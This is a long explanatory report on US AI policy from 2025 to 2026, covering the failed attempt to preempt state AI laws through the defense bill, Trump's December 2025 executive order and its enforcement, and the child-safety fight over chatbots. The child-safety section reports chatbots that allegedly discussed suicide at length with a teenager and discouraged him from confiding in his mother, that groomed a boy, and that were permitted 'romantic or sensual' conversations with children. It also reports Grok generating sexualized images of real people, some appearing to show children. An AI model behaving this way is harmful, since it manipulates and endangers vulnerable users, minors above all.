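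DeSantis also answered Sacks's warning that California would write the rules for everyone. "That's not a reason to take away Florida's rights," he said, according to Orlando Weekly, adding that technology companies were inclined to be "woke" without prompting from California. His reply does not address Sacks's point about the size of California's market, but Florida also had something to lose from preemption, because DeSantis was about to propose his own AI bill and the state already had a law allowing residents to sue social media platforms over some kinds of censorship.

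The provision's sponsors never published a text, so nobody outside the negotiations could say whether it would have covered a law like that. DeSantis attacked a ten-year ban, which was the House's version from May. Bloomberg Government reported that the new provision would preempt "some" state laws, and other proposals in circulation would have replaced state laws with a narrow set of federal standards. Opponents could assume the worst, and the sponsors could not correct them without showing a draft.

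### The rest of the opposition

Like DeSantis, Governors Spencer Cox of Utah and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas opposed the provision, as did Marjorie Taylor Greene, who again cited states' rights. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, told Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, that Trump's AI policy was unpopular because his main adviser, Sacks, represented an industry whose interests conflicted with those of Trump's voters.

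Steve Bannon's warnings about jobs on *War Room*, which Axios dated to at least the spring, helped keep Trump's supporters interested in the subject. There is less reason to credit him with this result than with Blackburn's reversal in July, because the Republicans who explained the provision's failure cited committee customs and the lack of a federal framework.

Josh Hawley gave his reasons for opposing the moratorium on *Washington Watch*, a Christian conservative program, and The Washington Stand's *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025) quoted him at length. He granted that some state had probably passed a "crazy regulation", but said that federalism meant tolerating such laws. He wanted to protect laws on deepfake pornography, the online tracking of children and child trafficking, and said most of them came from Republican states. "Why would we want to cut their legs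 out from under them?" he asked. He also claimed that no state regulation touching AI could have survived, though no one could know that without a legislative text.

Democrats could stop the provision more simply, by refusing to vote for a defense bill that contained it. On November 20, Senators Edward Markey and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts asked their Democratic colleagues to oppose any such version, writing that "Democrats have direct control over whether the AI moratorium is enacted into law" (Markey and Warren 2025). The provision's sponsors were counting on Democrats to want a defense bill more than they disliked preemption. Brian Schatz of Hawaii had already called the provision "a poison pill" and promised to block it, and in the House the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) voted by a supermajority to oppose it.

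On November 25, state officials wrote to Congress again, in a letter signed by 36 attorneys general and led by New Hampshire, New York, North Carolina and Utah (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). The signatories came from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. They included the attorney general of Louisiana, Scalise's state, but not those of Florida, Missouri or Arkansas, although DeSantis, Hawley and Sanders, all politicians from those states, were fighting the provision.

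The attorneys general repeated many of their examples from May and also cited privacy law. The association explained in *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* that twenty states had comprehensive privacy statutes, most of which let consumers opt out of high-risk automated decisions. A broad ban on regulating automated decisions could have suspended those rights even in states that had never passed an AI-specific law.

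The attorneys general invited Congress to work with them on federal rules. A separate letter published by the California Attorney General set the condition that any federal law be "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that every state could add stricter rules. This would give consumers everywhere minimum protection, but it would leave companies with the patchwork of state rules they wanted Congress to remove.

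The state legislators sent their letter on November 24 with 280 signatures, and the count later passed 290. The signers answered the coalition's appeals to innovation by arguing that a freeze would stifle "innovation in policy design", in a passage MeriTalk quoted. MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* lists the first 280 signers as 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent, from 43 states.

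More legislators signed than in June, when 260 from all 50 states did, but the number of Republicans fell from 130 to 103. The number of attorneys general fell from 40 to 36. Trump's public endorsement may have made some Republicans more cautious, though the organizers also had only about a week to collect names. Opposition in the states was still bipartisan, but the legislators who signed were no longer evenly split between the parties.

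### How the provision failed

The first serious obstacle was Mike Rogers of Alabama, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee. He told Politico he would oppose the provision because Congress adds outside measures to the defense bill only "when the four corners of the committees of jurisdiction agree to it". The four corners are the chairman and the senior minority member of the relevant committee in each chamber. This custom gives Democrats a veto, although the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push* called Rogers's concerns procedural. If the relevant committees were the two that had handled the moratorium in the summer, one of the four corners was Maria Cantwell, who had cosponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium.

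Other members of the defense committees also gave the provision little support. Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, dismissed it as a giveaway to Big Tech. The committee's Republican chairman, Roger Wicker of Mississippi, said he had not "been focusing on" it. Rob Wittman, a Virginia Republican on the House committee, sympathized with companies facing a patchwork of laws, but told reporters that Congress should not override those laws without "a really thoughtful framework" to replace them, according to Government Technology's *White House Continues Push for AI Regulations Ban*.

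The White House kept pressing over the Thanksgiving recess. By December 1, Everett (2025) reported in *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* that congressional leaders would not let the dispute stop the defense bill from passing. This left the sponsors in a weak position, because they had chosen the bill for being one that had to pass, and its managers wanted to remove anything that might delay it for the same reason.

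On December 2, Senate Majority Leader John Thune said the White House was looking for wording that "preserves states' rights", but that "both sides are kind of dug in". The same day, Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Hawley answered on X that the "terrible provision" should stay out. Negotiators released the final text on December 7 without the preemption provision, and on December 11 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws instead.

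Neither chamber voted on the provision, so its support can't be compared with the July vote count. The two attempts also failed for different reasons. In July the sponsors probably had the simple majority they needed until Blackburn changed her mind. In December they also needed Democrats, and Hawley, Blackburn and Ron Johnson welcomed the provision's exclusion. Attaching preemption to the defense bill might have won over some reluctant senators, since few like to vote against a defense bill. Warren and Markey could not prove that Democrats would hold firm, but they only had to convince leaders who wanted the bill finished by mid-December that the risk was plausible.

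The sponsors could have sought Democratic votes by offering a federal standard in return. Schatz, one of their loudest opponents, said it "would be one thing" if Congress set a national standard that preempted the states, but he saw Congress as telling them that "none of you all can do anything until we figure it out". The White House does not seem to have had a standard ready. A draft executive order that leaked on November 19 would have directed Sacks to help recommend one, but he was already asking Congress to override the state laws.

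Republican governors were an obstacle for the sponsors in both attempts. In June, 17 of them had asked Congress to protect laws their states had already passed. By December, DeSantis had his own program to defend, which he announced two days after Scalise gave up the attempt. Thune's search for wording that preserved states' rights suggests that Senate leaders took such objections seriously, but such wording was hard to draft because the sponsors wanted to suspend the states' right to regulate AI.

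### Whether Congress had rejected a national standard

Supporters said they had lost the defence bill as a vehicle for preemption and would find another. Scalise said in the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis rolls out AI regulation proposal as Trump warns states to defer* that preemption was important but was something "you have to build a separate coalition on". Cruz told Fox News that discussions were continuing and that the White House was driving them.

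They were right that few of their opponents had rejected a national standard in principle. Hawley told the same outlet that he agreed with people who wanted one, adding, "we can start by banning chat bots for minors". Blackburn's spokesperson said she wanted federal standards to rein in companies that prey on children. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, thought Congress could borrow the states' better ideas, and blamed its own slowness for the laws the industry disliked, according to *AI regulation delays plague Congress* (Everett, 2025). Ron Johnson, the exception, doubted that Congress could write a good AI law at all and did not trust the experts advising it, since they had "vested interests".

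But the standards these senators described were mostly new restrictions on AI companies, while the coalition wanted a federal standard mainly to escape state restrictions. To win the senators' votes, the coalition would have to accept federal rules it had spent the year resisting, and each concession could lose it support among Republicans who wanted light regulation.

Some Democrats were willing to bargain. On November 18, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts accused House Republicans of holding hearings on the dangers of chatbots while they worked "behind closed doors" to "kneecap state legislatures", Common Dreams reported. But by June 2026 she was working with Jay Obernolte, the moratorium's promoter in the House, on a draft federal framework that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state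 laws* (2026).

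## Presidential orders on AI from January 2025 to summer 2026

The deregulation coalition got far more from Trump than from Congress. In his first eleven months back in office, he repealed President Biden's AI order and ordered his officials to sue states or withhold money from them over their AI laws. The repeal took effect at once, but the campaign against the states moved slowly because Trump needed agencies, courts or Congress to stop a state law.

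### The repeal of Biden's order and the AI Action Plan

Biden's October 2023 order mostly gave instructions to federal agencies. According to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in an archive of AI policies, it aimed to promote innovation and competition while protecting privacy, reducing algorithmic discrimination and addressing job disruption. The order also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. This requirement was then the closest thing to a federal safety rule for frontier models.

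Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, according to the notes to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Three days later he signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which said American AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and gave Sacks and other advisers 180 days to write a plan.

The repeal was the coalition's most complete and easiest win. A president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature, and few people on the right had reason to defend this one. The repeal also left state laws alone, so it did not provoke the governors and senators who later fought preemption.

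The White House released the plan, *Winning the AI Race*, on July 23, three weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium. The law firm Skadden (2025) summarized the plan's approach as deregulation, permitting, government procurement and export control. The White House said federal AI funding should not go to states with burdensome AI regulations, but that Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws". It did not define "burdensome" or "prudent". The threat to withhold funding resembled the one in Cruz's broadband text, but agencies could carry it out through grants they already controlled, without a new vote in Congress.

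On the same day, Trump signed an order against "woke AI" that required federal agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order covered federal purchases, not state laws. But the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) pointed out that it contrasted accuracy with ideology in the same way as the December order, in which Trump used the same argument against Colorado.

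### The order of December 11, 2025

Trump signed the December order in the Oval Office with Sacks, Lutnick and Cruz beside him. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens with three complaints about state laws: that they create fifty different regimes, which are hardest on start-ups; that they increasingly require companies to build ideological bias into their models; and that some of them regulate beyond the state's borders, which interferes with interstate commerce. Sacks and a16z had been making the arguments about start-ups and interstate commerce for months.

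To support the complaint about bias, Trump cited a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", in which an automated system treats people worse because of characteristics such as race or sex. He said the law might force AI models "to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

The order then declares a national policy of AI dominance through a "minimally burdensome" framework, and most of its instructions concern state laws that conflict with this policy. Congress had not enacted such a framework, so a state law could conflict with the order without conflicting with any federal statute.

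Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws. It could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful in the attorney general's judgment.

The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution, including its protection of free speech. The wording on outputs fits Trump's complaint about Colorado. The wording on disclosure could be used against the frontier-model laws of California and New York, since California's requires published safety reports. In February 2026 two House Republicans, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick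 Langworthy of New York, asked Lutnick to examine their own states' laws, naming Colorado's discrimination law and New York's RAISE Act, which covers frontier models (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy send letter*, 2026).

The largest threat was to broadband funding. In 2025 the administration had rewritten the rules of BEAD, the federal broadband fund, to favor the cheapest ways of connecting homes. The savings left about $21 billion in "non-deployment funds", money that states would not need for their planned networks. Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make states with laws on the list ineligible for those funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". In June, the Senate parliamentarian had limited Cruz's conditions to $500 million of new money. Trump's threat covered about 42 times that amount, and many states were already counting on the funds.

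Other agencies had to consider similar conditions for their discretionary grants, meaning grants whose recipients the agency chooses. A state with an AI law that conflicted with the order might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce that law during the grant. Each agreement would work like the moratorium, but would apply to a single state and be tied to a single grant.

Trump also gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) until 90 days after Commerce published its list to start considering a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. He gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, 90 days to explain when that ban overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs.

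Finally, Sacks and Kratsios were to recommend a federal law preempting state AI laws that conflict with the order. The White House later released such a recommendation as a "national policy framework".

### What the exemptions protected

The order bars the recommendation to Congress from proposing to preempt lawful state rules on child safety, most data center matters, or state governments' own purchase and use of AI. It also allows exemptions for other topics "as shall be determined".

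These exemptions limit only the request for legislation, not the task force, the list or the conditions on funding. Commerce could put a child-safety law on its list, and the state that passed it could lose broadband money, even though the White House had promised not to ask Congress to override such laws. The White House said separately that it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*. That assurance was broader than the exemptions, but it is not in the order.

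Populist pressure probably helped produce the exemptions. The moratorium the House passed in May had no exemption for child safety. One first appeared in Cruz's deal with Blackburn, who had asked for it. Three weeks after DeSantis's November posts against preemption, Trump wrote that a national framework should protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyrights and safeguard communities. His list is close to DeSantis's concerns and even closer to Blackburn's "children, creators, conservatives, and communities".

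But the attorneys general and many Democrats had also demanded protection for children, and a preemption bill would need Democratic votes in the Senate. Trump talked about protecting children and preventing censorship on November 18, a few hours after DeSantis's posts, so people at the White House were probably discussing both ideas before DeSantis posted.

The coalition also gave up little in these concessions. Sacks and a16z were willing to leave much of child protection to the states. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, the law on artists' voices that Blackburn had spent June trying to save, got no exemption. The promise to respect copyrights does not cover it, because copyright protects a recording or a song but not the sound of a singer's voice. The order does not address Bannon's complaint about jobs.

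The order Trump signed left the draft's threat over broadband money almost unchanged, judging by the draft terms quoted in a trade report reposted on longform.social. The opponents therefore had some influence on what Trump would ask of Congress, but apparently none on how he would use the broadband money in the meantime.

### Legal arguments over the order's reach

The executive order does not declare any state law void, and it requires officials to act "consistent with applicable law". Many headlines nevertheless reported that Trump had blocked states from passing AI laws. Mike Masnick attacked those headlines the next day in Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025), arguing, as DeSantis had, that an executive order cannot do that.

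Each instruction in the order depends on a separate legal claim, and some of the claims are weak. A defender of the order could argue that Trump was only telling officials to use powers they already had. The attorney general can ask a court to strike down an unconstitutional state law, and federal agencies can sometimes override state law with regulations, if Congress has given them authority over the subject.

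The claims in court are the least controversial, because a judge decides them. The law firm Baker Botts advised clients that Commerce's list would not invalidate any law. The Justice Department would have to sue and win an injunction, which could take months or years, and companies would have to obey the state law until then. The task force could speed this up by choosing a vulnerable law, but each ruling would cover only that law.

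The conditions on broadband money are harder to defend. Doris Matsui of California, a senior House Democrat on telecommunications, objected that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Congress controls federal spending, and courts expect it to state clearly any conditions on money for the states. The administration can point to the parts of the BEAD statute that the order cites, and to the order's instruction to go only as far as federal law allows. But the Senate considered a very similar condition in July 2025 and removed it by 99 votes to 1. That vote does not bind a court, but it makes it harder to argue that Congress had already given Commerce the power to impose such a condition.

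The FCC's authority is also doubtful. Congress created it to regulate communications by wire and radio, and a rule about what AI developers must disclose about their models may fall outside that purpose. The FCC could at least claim that a formal regulation has the force of law. Trump asked the FTC only for a policy statement, in which an agency explains how it reads a statute, and courts do not have to accept that reading.

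### Missed deadlines and Sacks's departure

The Justice Department met its deadline by setting up the AI Litigation Task Force in a memo of January 9, 2026, according to S&P Global.

The other agencies missed their deadlines. The list of state laws, the rule on broadband money and the FTC's statement were all due on March 11. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that none had appeared more than six weeks later. An FTC spokesman told Axios that its statement would come out "very soon", and the Commerce Department and the FCC did not reply.

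The delay to the list mattered most because other parts of the order depended on it. Without the list, Commerce could not say which states were ineligible for broadband funds, and the FCC's 90-day period could not begin. The task force could still sue, since the order allows it to choose targets that are not on the list.

Sacks left his White House post on March 26, two weeks after the missed deadlines, when his 130 days of service ran out. Mitchell noted that the days were not consecutive. The order had required officials to consult the holder of his post on almost everything, including which laws to challenge, which to list, which grants to restrict, and the work of both regulators. These duties stayed with the post when Sacks left.

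The science council he now co-chaired with Kratsios was a panel of volunteers from outside the government. Almost all of its first 13 members, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, were current or former chief executives of large technology companies (Taylor, 2026, *White House Announces PCAST Members*). The coalition kept its access to the president, but its main advocate no longer had a formal role in carrying out the order. His departure cannot explain why the agencies missed the March deadlines, though it may have slowed their later work.

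### The broadband money

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, announced on March 6 that its broadband rule would be late. Its head, Arielle Roth, said the agency needed more time to review comments and hear from state officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026).

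At a House hearing on June 30, Roth promised guidance on the remaining money "this summer". Matsui, who was already sponsoring a bill to repeal the order, asked whether states would lose the money because of their AI laws. Roth spoke of a "symbiotic relationship" between broadband and AI but said there was "no final decision".

NTIA issued guidance on September 3 that mainly covered homes and businesses that still had no service. It put off decisions on other uses of the money until it knew what connecting these places would cost. An outside estimate put that cost at $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, which would leave at least $11 billion. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) gave the timeline as up to 97 days to settle which places qualify, 90 for bidding and 90 for federal approval. If each step took the full time, the states would wait until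 June 2027. Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reported that the states were still asking at the end of September how they could use all the funds.

The administration withheld about $20 billion in total from all the states, including those with no significant AI laws. A state could not have released its share by repealing an AI law, because no rule yet tied the money to such laws. The delay may still have frightened some legislators, who did not know which laws would be penalized under the final rule.

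In June, California and Illinois, which both have ambitious AI legislation, were the only states still waiting for approval of their main broadband plans. Representative Nanette Barragán of California doubted it was a coincidence that both are among the most Democratic states. Roth denied that she had been told to slow California's application or was holding it to a different standard. The December order does not affect the funding for those plans, so the delay is weak evidence of a penalty for AI laws.

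### The FTC's proposal against "ideological" state laws

The FTC published its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on July 1, almost four months late. Its two sitting commissioners voted to seek public comment. The FTC bases its argument on the federal ban on deceptive business practices. It argues that consumers expect an AI system to give accurate answers, partly because of what companies tell them about it. A company that secretly steers the answers toward some other aim may therefore deceive its customers, even if it does so to comply with a state law.

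The FTC concluded from this that a state law requiring such steering may conflict with the federal ban. The agency again used Colorado as its example. The FTC (2026) said in announcing the proposal that the state's law "appears to coerce companies" into serving the state's ideological objectives, and described such a law as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Implied preemption means that a federal law overrides a state law without an explicit provision to do so, usually because a company cannot obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress intended.

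The FTC concedes in its own text that a company may avoid deceiving people by telling them truthfully what its model aims to do. The law firm Steptoe read this to mean that a company could comply with both laws by displaying a clear and persistent notice that its system puts compliance with state law ahead of the accuracy consumers expect. If such a notice is enough, companies can comply with both laws. The FTC could still say that Colorado's law obstructs the purpose of the federal ban, but that is harder to argue when the purpose is to stop companies from misleading people.

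The FTC proposal drew criticism from people with different aims. An analysis in Tech Policy Press (2026) found no serious argument for preemption in the proposal, but did find a fairly aggressive theory of the FTC's power to regulate AI models. Miller and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* that even supporters of preemption worried about free speech or doubted that the plan would work. The digital rights group EFF, with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal, calling it an unconstitutional attempt to regulate lawful speech.

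According to the analysis in Tech Policy Press, the coalition had wanted an agency to free AI companies from state rules, but the FTC responded by asserting its own power to punish companies whose models it considers ideologically distorted. A future administration could use the same power with a different idea of distortion.

It was also unclear how many state laws the proposal would affect. The FTC did not respond when a reporter from the news service Stateline asked whether it thought any state or city laws were violating federal law, according to an article in Westword. Colorado had weakened its AI law in May, before the proposal came out, so that it mainly required companies to tell people when AI influences important decisions about them. The Associated Press connected that change to pressure from the state's Democratic governor, Jared Polis.

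### The lawsuits in Colorado and Minnesota

On April 24, 2026, the Justice Department joined a suit that Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against Colorado over the state's AI law. PPC Land (2026) described this as the first time the federal government had directly joined litigation against a state AI law. The law was due to take effect on June 30, and the department asked the court to declare it invalid and block it.

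The department mainly argued that Colorado was violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026), whereas Sacks had emphasized interstate commerce. On this view, a developer who must prevent unequal outcomes between groups has to adjust its model with race, sex or religion in mind, and therefore discriminate. The argument suits Colorado's law but would be little use against California's rules on safety reports, which do not require developers to treat groups of people differently.

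In June the Associated Press reported that the White House had shown no sign of carrying out its threat to sue states over their AI laws or withhold money from them. That overlooks the Colorado case, unless the AP meant only suits that the federal government files itself. The AP also reported that state legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. The White House had more success lobbying Republican legislators directly, as it did in Utah.

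On May 7, Minnesota passed the law at issue in the next case. It bans AI "nudification", in which a user submits a photograph of a real person and gets back a realistic image of them undressed. The law applies to those who run websites and software as well as the people who make the images. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000, and xAI said they could be liable without knowing about an image or intending anyone to make it. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office reported in *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) that legislators approved the ban by 197 votes to 1. The office cited an estimate that xAI's Grok had generated about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

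xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it violated the First Amendment. The company said its own policies already forbade users from making sexualized images of real people without consent. On August 18 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, a document in which the government gives its views in a case to which it is not a party. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported that the department argued that the state law went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. It took no side on whether the judge should block the law.

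States often set stricter rules than Congress does, and a state law is not invalid merely because it goes further than federal law. To have such a law struck down, the department would need to show that Congress meant its own rules to be the limit, or that the state had violated the Constitution. The filing was therefore cautious, and much weaker than the department's request to strike down Colorado's law.

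It was nevertheless hard to reconcile with the White House's assurance about laws that protect children. Minnesota's ban also covers images of adults, so the administration could say it was not strictly a child-safety law. But Keith Ellison, the state's attorney general, defended it partly as a measure against child sexual abuse material, and legislators from both parties had voted for it almost unanimously. The ban was a poor example of the burdensome ideological regulation Trump had complained about in December.

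The department's choice of cases seems to follow xAI's legal disputes more than the coalition's priorities. Sacks and Scalise had worried most about California and New York, but the department intervened where xAI, Musk's company, had already sued. It also helped xAI in a dispute unrelated to state AI laws. In June it asked a court to dismiss a suit by the NAACP, a civil rights organization, and other groups over pollution from gas turbines at an xAI data center in Mississippi (Daly and Condon, 2026, *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit*). In that case the department defended a state's authority, arguing that Mississippi was responsible for permits and had decided that the turbines did not need one. Musk was the largest donor to Trump's 2024 campaign, but the filings do not show whether that influenced the department. It may instead have found it easier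 to join a suit than to start one.

In Minnesota, Judge Donovan Frank refused on September 4 to block the law. He ruled that xAI had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm, partly because it had waited nearly three months to sue, and found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State". He did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). On October 2 a federal appeals court suspended the law while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether the Justice Department's filing affected the decision.

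## Child safety: parents, attorneys general and the senators who took up chatbots

Trump's December 2025 order exempted lawful state rules on child safety from the preemption bill he wanted from Congress. Child safety produced more agreement than most other AI questions. People who disagreed about China, jobs and federal power could agree that a chatbot should not flirt with a child or encourage a teenager's suicidal thoughts. They also did not need to agree on how powerful AI would become, because companies were already selling the products that worried them.

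### The parents' lawsuits and the Senate hearing

Megan Garcia of Florida brought the first prominent case in October 2024, against Character.AI, a companion app on which users talk to invented characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after months of conversation with the app's chatbots. On August 26, 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine of California sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed suicide with him at length and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The Raines' case extended the problem to a general-purpose assistant that many teenagers use for homework, and that a law limited to companion apps might not have covered.

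Twelve days before the Raines sued, Reuters had published parts of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but called the passages mistaken and removed them. Written rules are harder for a company to describe as a malfunction than one disastrous conversation. Hawley opened an investigation the day after the report.

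On August 25, 44 attorneys general wrote to a dozen AI companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Google and Replika. The Louisiana Attorney General's *Attorney General Murrill leads 44 states* quotes their warning: "if you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." The attorneys general admitted that governments had acted too slowly on social media. They wished the companies success in the race for AI dominance, so a Republican could sign without questioning Trump's main goal for AI.

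The signers came from 42 states and two territories. They included the attorneys general of Florida, Missouri and Arkansas, who did not sign the letter against preemption three months later. That letter also cited harm to children, but signing it meant opposing Trump. JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) quoted the letter's complaint about AI tools "engaging children in highly inappropriate ways".

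Hawley held his hearing on September 16, 2025, in the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on crime, which he chairs. Garcia and Matthew Raine testified. In testimony quoted by K-12 Dive, Garcia has said her son was "manipulated and sexually groomed by chatbots" built to seem human. A Texas mother, appearing as Jane Doe, said Character.AI had tried to force her family into private arbitration and limit its liability to $100. OpenAI announced the same day that it would build a system to estimate its users' ages.

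### The GUARD Act

Six weeks later, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue (GUARD) Act. Democrats Mark Warner and Chris Murphy and Alabama Republican Katie Britt joined them, according to *Warner Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (2026), published by Warner's office. Blumenthal said social media had shown that technology companies could not regulate themselves. "I'm done with 'trust us,'" he said in remarks published by his office.

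The bill would ban companies from providing AI companions to anyone under 18. As introduced, it defined a companion as a chatbot that gives human-like responses and whose design encourages or facilitates simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. Chatbots would also have to disclose to users of all ages that they are not human and have no professional credentials.

Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicited them to commit self-harm or violence. The original text capped the fine at $100,000 per offense. That is a small sum for OpenAI, but a popular chatbot could lead to many offenses.

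The bill would require all chatbots to verify users' ages so that companies can exclude minors, reported Medill (2026), the news service of Northwestern University's journalism school. Under the original text, a company would have to check a government identity document or use another reasonable method, and a typed-in birth date would not be enough. Adults would have to pass the check too.

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill on April 30, 2026, while parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The vote was 22 to 0. Hawley said the bill had overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry" (Fox News, *Hawley champions GUARD Act*). The committee's members include Ted Cruz, who wrote the Senate version of the moratorium, and Thom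 Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep it.

The unanimous committee vote shows that senators did not want to oppose the parents in public, but they might still not give the bill time on the Senate floor, where a single objection could force its sponsors to find 60 votes. Senators also disagreed about the remedy. In June, John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, which puts more weight on privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

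By November 2026 Hawley was trying to pass a child safety measure through the annual defense bill, which he had wanted to keep free of preemption a year earlier. He and Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, had placed the measure in a package of amendments to the Senate's version, Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*. It would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse. On November 16 the two senators introduced another bill to stop companies from forcing such cases into arbitration, the practice Jane Doe had described. Without such a ban, a company's terms of service could keep families out of court even if they had a right to sue.

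### The Kids Online Safety Act and California's chatbot law

Marsha Blackburn's main child-safety bill, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), is older than the dispute over chatbots. She wrote it with Blumenthal, and it would place a legal duty of care on platforms, requiring them to take reasonable steps to protect minors from certain harms. The Senate passed an earlier version 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it.

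In November 2026, 45 attorneys general asked Congress to pass the current Senate version. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Effort* (2026) says it would set minimum standards for social media and gaming platforms while letting states add their own protections. A bill with that scope might not cover a stand-alone chatbot. In August, a Senate committee approved four bills on addictive design and AI chatbots, but the House had already passed a package that several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Large majorities in both chambers wanted to protect children online but could not agree on a law.

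States moved faster. Newsom signed California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit images and remind the user every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so families do not have to wait for the attorney general to act.

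Unlike the GUARD Act, California's law lets teenagers keep using companion chatbots. On the day he signed it, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill because he thought its broad restrictions might amount to a ban on minors' use of AI. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, also relies on suicide-response procedures and regular reminders that the companion is not human. Other states were adding safeguards for minors in 2026 while Congress waited, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026).

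California's special protections for minors depend on whether the operator knows a user is a minor, so a company that never checks ages may have fewer duties than one that does. The GUARD Act would close that gap by requiring age checks, and privacy groups object to it because of that requirement.

### Objections about privacy and free speech

An age check would connect a person's identity to a service on which people discuss their health, marriages and fears. The bill's supporters can reply that a company need not keep the identity document after checking it, but users would have to trust the company and its contractors to delete it. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said hackers had obtained about 70,000 users' identity photos from a contractor that handled age appeals. Estimating age from behavior avoids collecting documents, but it makes mistakes, and an adult mistaken for a child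 may have to produce a document anyway.

The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill* reported that civil liberties groups also consider the bill's language too broad. Any chatbot that responds kindly to a lonely teenager could arguably facilitate "emotional interaction". A company facing prosecution might shut minors out of its general assistant as well, including those who want help with algebra. Hawley could answer that ChatGPT was a general assistant when Adam Raine used it. Such a law is hard to draft because a narrow definition would leave out the product in the best-known case and a broad one would cover almost every chatbot.

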